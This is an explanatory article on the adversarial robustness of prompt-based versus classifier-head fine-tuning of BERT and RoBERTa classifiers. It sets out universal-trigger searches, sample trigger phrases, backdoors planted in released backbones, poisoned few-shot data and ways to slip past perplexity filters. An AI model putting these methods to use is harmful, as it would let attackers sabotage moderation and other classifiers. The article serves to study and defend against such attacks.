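# Adversarial robustness of prompt-based fine-tuning compared with classifier-head fine-tuning

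## Two ways to fine-tune a classifier and three ways to attack it

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "hateful" or "harmless" for a post. Developers commonly start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the pretrained model is called the backbone. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the classifier still gives correct answers when someone deliberately alters the text to make it fail, for instance by swapping a word for a near-synonym or inserting an odd phrase, while a human reader would still choose the same class.

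There are two common ways to get class predictions from the backbone. Classifier-head fine-tuning adds a new output layer. Prompt-based fine-tuning has the model fill a blank in a sentence with a word that stands for the class, without adding a layer.

### From masked words to class scores

Both methods start from a model trained to fill in blanks. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained the model to predict them from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], replaced some of the rest with random tokens, and left the others unchanged.

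The network turns each input token into a hidden vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is 768 in the smaller BERT model and 1,024 in the larger. To predict a masked word, it multiplies the vector at [MASK] by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture, was also trained to predict masked words and is the base model in several of the robustness studies.

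BERT inputs begin with a special token, [CLS]. Pretraining used its vector for a secondary task, predicting whether one sentence actually followed another. Devlin and colleagues caution that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned.

**The classifier head.** Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, use a one-line film review as their example: "No reason to watch it." With a classifier head, the network reads [CLS] followed by the review, and only the vector at [CLS] goes on to the output layer. A new weight matrix *W*, with one row per class, turns that vector into class scores:

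$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_{\text{CLS}})_y, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times d}$$

Here *x* is the review, *y* a class and *C* the number of classes. If the scores are −0.4 for "positive" and 1.1 for "negative", the softmax gives probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82. Training adjusts *W* and all the backbone's weights together. But *W* starts out random. With two classes and a vector of 1,024 numbers, it has 2,048 random parameters, so before training the scores carry no information about the review.

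RoBERTa's usual head contains far more of them, because it has two layers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W \tanh(D\, h_{\text{CLS}} + b) + c\big)_y$$

In the smaller RoBERTa model, *D* is a dense layer of 768 by 768, or 589,824 weights, compared with 1,536 in *W* for a two-class task. All of these weights start with random values. A user on the forum of Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of language models, asked about the dense layer in the thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?* after finding it in the code but not in the paper's description of fine-tuning. Another thread, *Finetuning a specific task when pretrained model isn't trained*, includes the library's warning that the weights of both layers are "newly initialized". BERT's head has only one layer.

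The [CLS] head is still a standard method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models for fast decisions, gives the single-layer formula with a bias term added. It describes the method's weakness as relying on one vector, which discards information in other tokens and in the middle layers.

**The template.** Prompt-based fine-tuning joins a fixed text, the template, to the same review: "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." The developer also picks a label word for each class, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The network computes the vector at [MASK] as it did in pretraining, and the class scores are the scores of those two words:

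$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_{M(y)} \cdot h_{\text{MASK}})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{M(y')} \cdot h_{\text{MASK}})}$$

*M(y)* is the label word of class *y*, and *w* is that word's row in the existing word-output matrix. The sum runs over the classes, so other words in the vocabulary don't affect the probabilities. Suppose "great" scores 6.2 and "terrible" 7.7. The gap is 1.5, as it was with the head, so the probabilities are again 0.18 and 0.82. Training again adjusts the whole model, but no parameter starts at a random value. The scores can be useful even before fine-tuning, because "terrible" is a more likely continuation of a dismissive review than "great" is.

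A template classifier built on RoBERTa also contains a dense layer of the same size as the head's, but pretraining has already set its weights. In Hugging Face's published code, the masked-word output consists of a dense layer, a normalisation step and the projection to the vocabulary, and *h* at [MASK] in the formula is the vector after the first two. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) reduces the comparison to Γ(*h* at [CLS]), where Γ is a new classifier, and Φ̃ᵀ*h* at [MASK], where Φ̃ consists of the columns of the pretrained word-output matrix that belong to the label words.

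The practitioner chooses the template and label words, and these choices affect accuracy when training data is scarce. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 16 examples per class of SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The model reached 92.7% accuracy with "great" and "terrible" as label words, and 91.5% with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative. Swapping "great" and "terrible", so that "terrible" meant positive, lowered accuracy to 83.2%, close to the classifier head's 81.4%. On SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, moving [MASK] from between the two sentences to the end lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

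One way to avoid this choice is to use several templates at once. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) does this in a method called MVP. A class may have several label words, and for each template MVP takes the highest score among them. It then averages each class's scores over the templates (four by default) and predicts the class with the highest average.

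### Origins in few-shot learning

Schick and Schütze (2020) introduced fine-tuning through templates in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. They wanted classifiers that learn from a handful of labelled examples, and argued that examples alone often don't show what the task is. Suppose one text praises a pizza, another complains about the price of sushi, and each has an unexplained label. A reader can't tell which label belongs to a third text that calls a pizza average and overpriced, unless they know that the task is to spot remarks about prices. A template adds such a task description to the input.

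Their procedure, Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), fine-tunes a separate model for each template, uses these models together to label a large amount of unlabelled text, and trains a final classifier, which has an ordinary head, on the newly labelled text. The robustness studies mostly skip this last step and test the template models themselves, so their findings about "PET" concern a somewhat different method from the one Schick and Schütze proposed.

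With ten labelled examples in all, PET assigned 87.5% of news items to the correct one of four topics, while head fine-tuning got 25% right, which is chance. With 1,000 examples, both scored 86.9%. The comparison slightly favours templates, because PET also learned from unlabelled text. Gao and colleagues removed that advantage with LM-BFF, which uses only the few labelled examples, searches for templates automatically and can add worked examples ("demonstrations") to each input. Across 15 tasks, it beat head fine-tuning by 11 points on average and by up to 30. They argue that the 2,048 new parameters in a classifier head are hard to learn from 32 examples, whereas a template adds none and keeps the new task close to the model's pre-training task.

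Neither reason matters much when labelled data are plentiful. Raman and colleagues found that templates added almost nothing to ordinary accuracy on full training sets, which they believe is why earlier work had not fine-tuned whole models with them. So the few-shot setting became the natural place to study templates, and some robustness tests compare a template classifier that has seen a few dozen examples with a head classifier that has seen tens of thousands.

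### What the attacker can see

The robustness tests differ first of all in what the attacker knows about the classifier.

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has only the backbone and some plain text. Someone else will later fine-tune the backbone for a task the attacker does not know, on data the attacker never sees. The attacker therefore searches the backbone for universal triggers, short token sequences that spoil its predictions of masked words, in the hope that they will also mislead any classifier fine-tuned from it. A successful trigger can be reused on many inputs without querying the classifier. Xu and colleagues also consider an attacker who trains the backbone to respond to a chosen token, which creates a backdoor, and then releases the tampered model for others to download. Unlike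 universal triggers, which exploit weaknesses left by ordinary pretraining, a backdoor attack tests how well planted behaviour survives fine-tuning.

Other attackers target the fine-tuned classifier. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that requires no knowledge of the model's architecture, weights or training data. The attacker can submit any text and see the prediction and its confidence score, then use these outputs to search for near-synonyms that change the prediction for each input. This attacker knows less about the weights than one who has the backbone, but far more about the fine-tuned classifier. Because the search adapts to its target, the same attack produces different altered texts for a head classifier and a template classifier.

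A fixed test set gives every classifier the same misleading inputs instead of attacking each classifier directly. AdvGLUE, introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), is one such set, and many of its inputs were made in advance against stand-in BERT and RoBERTa models. Using the same texts makes for a clean comparison, but a classifier can score well because its weak points differ from those of the stand-ins. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) tests template classifiers on AdvGLUE and lists among its limitations that the examples were not generated using the gradients of the models under test.

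### Four metrics

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, which Jin and colleagues call after-attack accuracy, is the share it gets right after the attack, with inputs it misclassified from the start counted as errors. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Relative drop is the clean score minus the adversarial score, divided by the clean score.

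Take two invented classifiers, each tested on the same 1,000 inputs before and after an attack:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 900 |
| Still correct after it | 480 | 495 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 48% | 49.5% |
| Attack success rate | 320/800 = 40% | 405/900 = 45% |

For A, one minus the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy is 1 − 48/80 = 40%, which equals the attack success rate. The two are always equal, because if *n* of *N* inputs are right before the attack and *r* of those stay right, the attack success rate is (*n* − *r*)/*n*, or 1 − (*r*/*N*)/(*n*/*N*). Relative drop is the same number. The table also shows that two honest reports of one experiment can rank A and B differently, since B has the higher robust accuracy but A loses a smaller share of its correct answers.

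The equation requires the same inputs on both sides, which AdvGLUE does not provide. Its clean score comes from the ordinary test data of GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Its adversarial score comes from a separate collection, and people wrote some of its examples from scratch, so those have no unaltered originals. Relative drop on AdvGLUE is therefore a ratio of two scores, not a count of correct answers that became wrong under attack. Relative drop also favours weak classifiers. On a two-class task, a model that falls from 55% to 50% has a relative drop of only 9%, while one that falls from 95% to 60% has a relative drop of 37%, even though the second is still better under attack.

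Attack success rates also need careful reading. Xu and colleagues try several triggers on each input and count a success if any one of them changes the prediction. If three triggers each fool a classifier on 20% of inputs, the combined success rate can be anywhere from 20%, when they all work on the same inputs, to 60%, when no two work on the same input. Wang and colleagues report how often each attack succeeded against the stand-in models, so their rates don't measure the classifiers that others later test on AdvGLUE.

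Published work using these tests has not settled which method produces the more robust classifier. Researchers studying universal triggers treat templates as a security problem, while those studying word substitution recommend them as a protection, and results on AdvGLUE have supported both views. Both groups start from the observation that a template keeps the classifier close to its backbone. Xu and colleagues argue that this closeness passes the backbone's weaknesses on to every classifier built on it. Raman and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of head classifiers to a lack of closeness, because their task is unlike pretraining and they add a layer of randomly initialized weights.

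## Universal triggers found on the pretrained model alone

If a template keeps a classifier close to its backbone, a phrase that confuses the backbone should confuse the classifier too. Xu and colleagues tested this with AToP (adversarial triggers on prompt-based learning), a method that searches for such phrases before any classifier exists.

### How the search works

The search runs on plain text from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each passage the researchers replace one word with [MASK], insert a candidate trigger nearby, and read off the probability that the backbone gives to the missing word. They want a trigger that makes this probability low in many unrelated passages, so they minimise

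$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}'|}\sum_{(x',\,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}'} \log F(x', t)_y$$

Here *t* is the trigger, 𝒟′ is the set of masked passages *x′* with their missing words *y*, and *F* is the probability of the correct word once the trigger is in place. Suppose the backbone gives the correct word a probability of 0.60 in an untouched passage and 0.05 with the trigger. The logarithm of that probability falls from −0.5 to −3.0. The objective is the average of this logarithm over 𝒟′ with the trigger present, and it includes no class or label word. Xu and colleagues assume that a backbone that can no longer restore a word in an encyclopedia article will also have trouble choosing between "good" and "bad" after a film review.

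Trying every possible trigger is out of the question. RoBERTa has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows some 3 × 10²³ triggers of five tokens. Gradients narrow the search. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the gradient of the objective with respect to that vector shows how the objective would change if the vector moved slightly in any direction. The effect of replacing token *tᵢ* with another token *w* is then approximately

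$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_w - e_{t_i})^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{t_i}} \mathcal{L}(t)$$

where *e* stands for a token's embedding. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough, because going from one token to another is a jump and not a slight movement, so the search takes only the five most promising replacements and computes the true objective for each. It works through the trigger position by position and keeps the five best triggers found so far, instead of committing to one. This is the beam search. It then repeats the round on a new batch of 16 passages, and uses 512 passages in all for each trigger.

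*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) credits the underlying technique to a 2019 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues, who applied it to models for particular tasks, such as sentiment analysis. It also notes a drawback of the technique, which is that longer triggers come out as nonsense because the search updates each token separately. Xu and colleagues kept the technique but applied it to the pretraining task, which all classifiers built on the backbone share.

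The researchers also imitated the layout of a template. Most templates put [MASK] near the beginning or end of the input, so they masked a word in the first or last tenth of each passage and placed the trigger at most four words away from it. Some triggers come from a search that mixed both layouts. Others, which the paper calls position-sensitive, come from a search that used only one. To use these, the attacker, who is otherwise assumed to know nothing about the classifier, must know whether the template comes before or after the text. This made little difference with five-token triggers, where the average success rate was 49.9% for position-sensitive triggers and 48.4% for mixed ones. With three-token triggers the gap was wider, at 36.0% and 29.3%.

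Many of the resulting phrases, such as "Videos Loading Replay", "Email Cancel Send" and "Copy Transcript Share", look like leftovers from web pages. Xu and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned spurious associations with such fragments from badly cleaned web text in its training data.

### Results on six tasks

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for six tasks: detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech; judging the sentiment of IMDB reviews and the shorter SST sentences; and sorting AG news items into four topics. They used 16 training examples per class, except for the harder fake-review and fake-news tasks, where they used 64. Each task had four templates. Two "manual" templates added wording such as "It was [MASK]." before or after the text, and two "null" templates placed [MASK] next to the text with no other words. The label words were ordinary words such as "real" and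 "fake".

The table gives attack success rates for five-token triggers, averaged over the four templates, with the spread the paper reports around each average. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Random tokens | Position-sensitive triggers | Same triggers on BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 17.7 | 36.0 (±21.2) | 38.3 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 12.8 | 61.8 (±23.9) | 47.7 |
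| Hate speech | 81.8 | 29.2 | 51.1 (±17.4) | 47.6 |
| IMDB | 85.7 | 8.1 | 43.7 (±7.4) | 18.6 |
| SST | 85.5 | 33.0 | 62.6 (±21.6) | 49.4 |
| AG news | 87.1 | 5.6 | 43.9 (±38.3) | 45.9 |
| Average | 83.8 | 17.7 | 49.9 | 41.3 |

On average, the attack overturned half of the correct answers, compared with 18% for random tokens. Both figures count a success if any one of three triggers works, so the comparison is fair, but a single attack trigger would average between 17% and 49.9%. Someone who cannot see the classifier's output doesn't know which trigger will work on a given post, and would have to submit the post three times, once with each trigger.

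The classifier looks worse when the figures are converted to robust accuracy. Multiplying each clean accuracy by the share of correct answers that survive gives it roughly 41% on the five two-class tasks, where random guessing would give 50%. It can fall below chance because the calculation uses the worst of its three answers.

The random-token column shows that three meaningless strings of five tokens overturned a third of the correct answers on SST. The attack therefore works partly because classifiers trained on very few examples are generally sensitive to meaningless text. The trigger search accounts for the remaining 30 points on SST, and for 32 points on average.

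### The template matters more than the average suggests

The spreads in the table are very wide. On AG News, the average is 43.9% and the spread is 38.3 points, so the effect of the same triggers must have ranged from severe to almost none depending on the template.

Most of this comes from the difference between manual and null templates. Averaged across both kinds of five-token trigger, the attack succeeded 33% of the time with manual templates and 65% with null ones. On AG news the rates were 7.6% and 60.5%, and on fake reviews 15.2% and 70.1%. Fake news was the exception, with similar rates of 60.9% and 65.4%. Whether the template came before or after the text had no consistent effect.

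Xu and colleagues report the difference without explaining it. A plausible reason is that a null template puts the trigger right beside [MASK], with little else to indicate what kind of word belongs there, whereas "It was" still indicates an adjective even with nonsense next to it. The headline figure overstates the danger for a typical template classifier, because developers normally write templates with words in them. For those classifiers, a third is a better estimate than a half. It is harder to say how much of that third is due to the search, because the paper gives the random-token rates only as averages over all templates. On AG News, the 7.6% for manual templates is barely above the overall random rate of 5.6%.

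More training data also weakened the attack when the researchers repeated it on classifiers trained with 8 to 128 examples per class. They did not test larger training sets, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would work on a template classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples. The amount of data does not explain the differences between tasks, since the attack succeeded about as often on the fake-news classifiers as on the SST ones, even though the fake-news classifiers had four times as many examples per class.

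### Transfer to BERT

An attacker may not know which backbone a developer chose, so Xu and colleagues also tested the triggers they had found on RoBERTa-large against template classifiers built from BERT-large. The five-token, position-sensitive triggers succeeded 41.3% of the time, down from 49.9% on RoBERTa-large. The three-token triggers averaged 38.7% on BERT-large and 36.0% on RoBERTa-large.

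This result does not fit well with the explanation that the triggers exploit dirty web text. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which should contain far fewer stray button labels such as "Replay" and "Cancel". Either the triggers exploit something that masked language models have in common, or much of the effect on BERT comes from the general sensitivity to junk described above. Random-token results for BERT-large would have helped to separate these two explanations, but the paper reports them only for RoBERTa-large.

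The researchers also ran a matching search against classifier heads, and its triggers did little better than random tokens. The claim that templates are the more dangerous choice is based on this experiment, which the next section examines.

### Backdoors planted before release

To plant a backdoor in the backbone, Xu and colleagues chose six rare tokens, such as "cf" and "mn", and gave each a fixed target vector. They then continued RoBERTa's pretraining for one pass over 30,000 Wikitext sentences, with an added loss that pulled the vector at [MASK] towards a token's target whenever that token was present. Because the attacker can't know which labels a developer will use later, the target vectors point in very different directions to make it likely that every label has at least one token that produces it.

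Attacks with the planted tokens succeeded 99.5% of the time on average against template classifiers trained from this backbone, and training with as many as 128 examples per class made little difference. The classifiers' clean accuracy was less than one point below that of classifiers built on the untouched backbone, so a developer would have had no obvious reason to suspect tampering.

These numbers measure a different risk from the 49.9%, because a backbone from a trustworthy source has no planted backdoor but can still have the weaknesses that AToP looks for. Found and planted triggers also have different effects inside the network. Xu and colleagues plotted the vectors at [MASK] and saw that found triggers usually displace them, but by less than planted ones do. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, measured the displacement for another planted backdoor in BERT. They used cosine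 similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Inserting the trigger left a clean model's output vectors almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97, while in the tampered model the similarity was 0.08. Their defence searches for input words that cause such large displacements. It detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors in tests on 15 pretrained models.

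The near-perfect success rate also depends on the template. In *NOTABLE*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) found that Xu and colleagues' backdoor remained effective with manual templates but was clearly weaker when the developer used templates found by automatic search. Their own attack ties the trigger directly to common answer words such as "yes" and "good" in the network's inner layers, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time on all six datasets. In a third variant, described in *BadPrompt* by Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), the backbone is clean, but a dishonest service provider poisons the few training examples that a customer has supplied.

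### LinkPrompt: triggers that read more naturally

A moderator who saw "Davis-[{Contentibility" in front of a news story would know that something was wrong. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, tried to make universal triggers less conspicuous. (This is a different Xu from the lead author of the original attack.) They kept the search and added a second term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(t) = -\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L} F(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

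The first term is the original objective. The second is the negative of the average probability that the backbone gives each trigger token after the tokens before it, so minimising it favours tokens that are likely to follow one another. *L* is the length of the trigger, and α is the weight on the second term. Setting α to zero gives the original method.

The new triggers include "Loading Results View", "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" and "Drink psychologists Researchers Say Mandatory Testing Is". They read like fragments of headlines and menus instead of broken code. When Xu and Wang asked ChatGPT which of two altered texts sounded more natural, it chose theirs over the original method's in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and the length of the trigger. They concede that the phrases still lacked naturalness in human evaluations. The second term makes the words of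 the trigger fit together, but it can't make them fit the surrounding text, because the same trigger is used for every input.

Xu and Wang used the same backbone, datasets and numbers of training examples as the original study. They placed the trigger only after the text, with one manual and one null template for each task. With five tokens and the best value of α for each dataset, success rates on RoBERTa-large exceeded 70% on all six tasks and approached 100% on AG news, SST and IMDB. These are best-case results, because an attacker who has never seen the classifier cannot find out which α suits it. Manual templates again gave considerable protection on four of the six tasks but made little difference on fake news and fake reviews. The earlier study also found little difference on fake news, but one of its largest gaps was on fake reviews.

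The results for transfer to BERT-large allow a stricter comparison, because Xu and Wang list them for every value of α. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates were:

| Trigger length | Original method (α = 0) | LinkPrompt, worst to best α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 60.8% | 38.4% to 43.9% |
| 5 tokens | 44.9% | 47.6% to 50.0% |
| 7 tokens | 49.1% | 51.8% to 58.4% |

With five or seven tokens the more natural triggers transferred somewhat better, whichever α was used. With three tokens they were much worse.

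Chance probably plays a large part in these differences. By the published formula, the second term always lies between −1 and 0, so with α at 0.001 it can change the objective by no more than 0.001. Yet that setting produced the 58.4% in the last row, nine points above the original method. A term that small may have changed the course of the search, but it can hardly have made the triggers more natural. The examples that Xu and Wang print for the original method are also identical to triggers in the earlier paper, where three-token, position-sensitive triggers averaged 38.7% on BERT-large, compared with 60.8% in the three-token row here. Different templates and newly trained classifiers may account for the gap. A difference of five or ten points between two trigger methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The results do support the finding that triggers can look much less like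 stray computer text and still work about as well. Xu and Wang also tested their triggers on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and those results belong with the later evidence on generative models.

### What a perplexity filter removes

Odd phrases suggest an obvious defence, which is to delete the odd words before classifying the text. Xu and colleagues built a filter of this kind using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

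$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is near 1 when every word in a text is easy to predict, and surprising words raise it. The filter leaves out one word at a time, recomputes the perplexity with the language model GPT2-large, and deletes any word whose absence lowers it. It works without access to the classifier or a list of known triggers.

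The filter cut the success rate of five-token, position-sensitive triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. Both filtered rates are lower than those of random tokens without a filter. The filter also reduced clean accuracy by 2.5 points on SST and 5 points on hate speech, because it deletes unusual words that carry meaning. It was much less effective against the planted backdoors, which still succeeded 80% of the time on SST and 88% on hate speech.

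Xu and Wang tested a similar filter, which deletes a word only if the effect on perplexity passes a threshold. The table compares the two for five-token triggers. The LinkPrompt column averages a stronger and a weaker group of triggers.

| Test | Loss of clean accuracy | Original triggers, before → after | LinkPrompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, Xu and colleagues | 2.5 points | 62.6% → 14.4% | – |
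| SST, Xu and Wang | 9.8 points | 62.6% → 41.6% | 75.4% → 54.8% |
| Hate speech, Xu and colleagues | 5.0 points | 51.1% → 17.9% | – |
| Hate speech, Xu and Wang | 15.9 points | 57.2% → 45.6% | 55.4% → 48.3% |

The filter should work less well on LinkPrompt because it evaluates words one at a time. In "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", the word "Console" is not surprising after "Sega", and deleting it would make "Controller" harder to predict. The whole phrase is out of place in a film review, but no single word stands out as clearly as it would in a string of unrelated tokens.

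The figures support this only in part. In the SST test, the filter lowered the success rate of both kinds of trigger by 21 points. LinkPrompt's average also combines two opposite results, since the stronger triggers fell from almost 100% to 46% while the weaker ones rose from 51% to 63%. The filter probably caused that rise by damaging the reviews themselves, since deleting words from a review is unlikely to improve a trigger. Such damage would also explain the loss of nearly ten points on unaltered text. Xu and Wang's version reduced clean accuracy by three to four times as much as the earlier one and removed much less of the attack, even for the original triggers. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore come from a badly adjusted filter. Both papers tested only triggers chosen without regard to the filter. An attacker who knew about it could include GPT2-large's perplexity in the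 search.

### Universal triggers in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 extend the idea to models that need no fine-tuning for each new task. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a text by returning a probability for each permitted answer. Jev's weights are secret, so the researchers could not use gradients. Instead, they made small random edits to a short suffix and kept the versions that shifted Jev's probabilities furthest towards the wrong answer on ten training documents. They barred words related to the question so that the suffix could not change the correct answer.

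One suffix per dataset overturned 43% of confident, correct decisions on unseen documents, while a neutral note of the same kind overturned none. The suffixes also worked across tasks, overturning an average of 18% of decisions over all pairs of datasets. The best one, found on computer science papers, overturned 90% to 100% of decisions in five other datasets with different questions. Most of the suffixes are garbled questions about whether "no" is accurate, and they have little in common with the scraps of web text found on RoBERTa.

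Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, stayed closer to the original method. They used four open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each unlabelled instruction, they recorded the model's preferred first token in its answer, then searched for a phrase that made those tokens less likely. As in AToP, the search does not use the tasks on which the phrase is later tested. The chosen phrases, one for each model, lowered scores on nine benchmarks by an average of 40.2 percentage points, compared with 24.3 points for the strongest competing method that also appended a fixed phrase.

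Both studies confirm that an attacker can find a phrase on one kind of text and reuse it on tasks not used in the search. In both, however, the attacker searches on the same model that is later attacked. Xu and colleagues' triggers had to keep working after the model was fine-tuned, and the choice between a template and a classifier head could make a difference at that step.

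## Whether classifier heads inherit weaknesses from the pretrained model

Phrases found using only the pretrained model mislead template classifiers about half the time. This counts against templates only if classifier heads built on the same model resist such phrases. Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that classifier heads do resist them, but their evidence is a single experiment.

### The [CLS] control

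A head reads the vector at [CLS] and not a masked word, so the researchers needed a new search objective. They tried two. One looked for triggers that make the backbone less likely to predict [CLS] at the position where [CLS] stands. The other, which gave the published results, looked for triggers that push the [CLS] vector as far as possible from its usual place:

$$\max_{t} \sum_{x\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \lVert F(x, \varnothing) - F(x, t) \rVert_2$$

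Here *F(x, t)* is the backbone's [CLS] vector for a plain text *x* with trigger *t* inserted, and ∅ means no trigger. Xu and colleagues then used these triggers on head classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large for the same six tasks. The table gives the results for five-token triggers and the random-token rates for template classifiers, all as percentages.

| Task | Clean accuracy, head | Searched triggers, head | Random tokens, head | Random tokens, template |
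|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.5 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 17.7 |
| Fake news | 86.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| Hate speech | 81.5 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 29.2 |
| IMDB | 80.0 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| SST | 78.1 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 33.0 |
| AG news | 86.1 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Average | 82.9 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

The searched triggers beat random tokens on every task, but only by an average of 2.3 points, and the difference on each task is smaller than the spread the paper reports. With three tokens, they did slightly worse than random ones, at 4.0% against 4.8%. When the results are converted to robust accuracy, the head classifiers scored about 74% on the five two-class tasks and the template classifiers about 41%.

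Xu and colleagues explain this with a plot of the [CLS] vectors, which moved very little when a trigger was inserted but a long way during fine-tuning. On this reading, fine-tuning moves the vector out of the region where the search took place, so the trigger becomes less effective. The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract, stating only that "so far" the researchers could not construct a trigger on the backbone that does better against heads.

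### Problems with the comparison

Neither search uses information about the later task. The search against templates still has a large advantage because it lowers the probability of the right word, which the backbone computes with the same word-output matrix that the template classifier will later use to compare "good" with "bad". The [CLS] search has no such link to the classifier head, because the head does not exist yet.

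A simple head with two classes shows why this matters. The classifier decides by the gap between two scores, (*w*₁ − *w*₂)·*h*, where *h* is the [CLS] vector. If a trigger moves *h* by δ, the gap changes by

$$(w_1 - w_2)\cdot\delta = \lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the shift and the direction that separates the classes. The search makes ‖δ‖ large and ignores θ. In RoBERTa-large, where vectors have 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/32, so a shift in an arbitrary direction would spend about 3% of its length on changing the decision. Real shifts are not random, and full fine-tuning also changes how the backbone responds to the trigger, but a long shift can clearly leave the prediction alone.

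RoBERTa is also an awkward model for this test because its developers dropped next-sentence prediction, the task that trained BERT's [CLS] vector during pretraining. An attack on masked-word prediction disrupts something the backbone does well, but it is less clear what an attack on RoBERTa's raw [CLS] vector disrupts.

Another explanation consistent with the plot is that the triggers barely moved the [CLS] vector even before fine-tuning. In that case, the search had already failed at its own objective, and there was little effect for fine-tuning to remove. A more direct test would have been to insert the triggers that fooled the template classifiers into the inputs of the head classifiers. Xu and colleagues report no such test, so their comparison changes both the classifier and the attack.

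They also do not state how many examples they used to train the heads, though they probably used about as many as for the template classifiers. The heads' 78.1% on SST is close to the 81.4% that Gao and colleagues got from a head trained on 16 examples per class, and far below the 95% or so that a smaller RoBERTa model reaches with the full training set. On fake news, unusually, the head scored higher on unaltered text than the template classifier did (86.2% against 76.8%), so the template classifier may have been easier to fool because it had learned the task less well.

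### Sensitivity to random insertions

Random tokens need no search objective, so they allow a fairer comparison of template classifiers and classifier heads. Adding five random tokens overturned 17.7% of the template classifiers' correct answers and 7.0% of the classifier heads' correct answers. Adding three overturned 12.4% and 4.8%, respectively.

This difference accounts for roughly 11 of the 41 percentage points between the attack's success rates on templates (49.9%) and heads (9.3%). The other 30 points come from the searches, but their objectives were unequal, so it is hard to say how many of them are due to the classifier.

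The trigger's position is a likely cause of the difference. In all four templates for each task, Xu and colleagues put the trigger between the text and the template, so it was always near [MASK]. They do not say where they put it when testing classifier heads. Half of the templates were also null templates, and triggers found by search fooled models with these more easily than models with templates containing words. If random tokens also fool models with null templates more easily, a model with a worded template may not be much more sensitive to random tokens than one with a classifier head.

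The gap also varies by task, from none on IMDB to over 22 points on hate speech and SST. Templates therefore do not always make a classifier fragile, even in these few-shot experiments.

### A second search, and the contrast with images

In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran another attack of this kind, the Softmax Attack, as a baseline. It uses only the weights of the clean backbone to search for inputs that will mislead whatever output layer someone adds later. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with classifier heads on full training sets of 12,000 to 67,000 examples to classify sentiment and detect toxic posts and spam.

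The attack did badly. With BERT, the triggers made the classifier put between 1% and 13% of texts in the wrong class on five of the six target labels. The sixth figure, 30% of toxic posts classified as harmless, overstates the attack's success because Zhang and colleagues include texts the classifier would have got wrong without a trigger, and this dataset is hard. RoBERTa's results were similar. This supports Xu and colleagues, since a different search also failed, this time on heads with far more training data.

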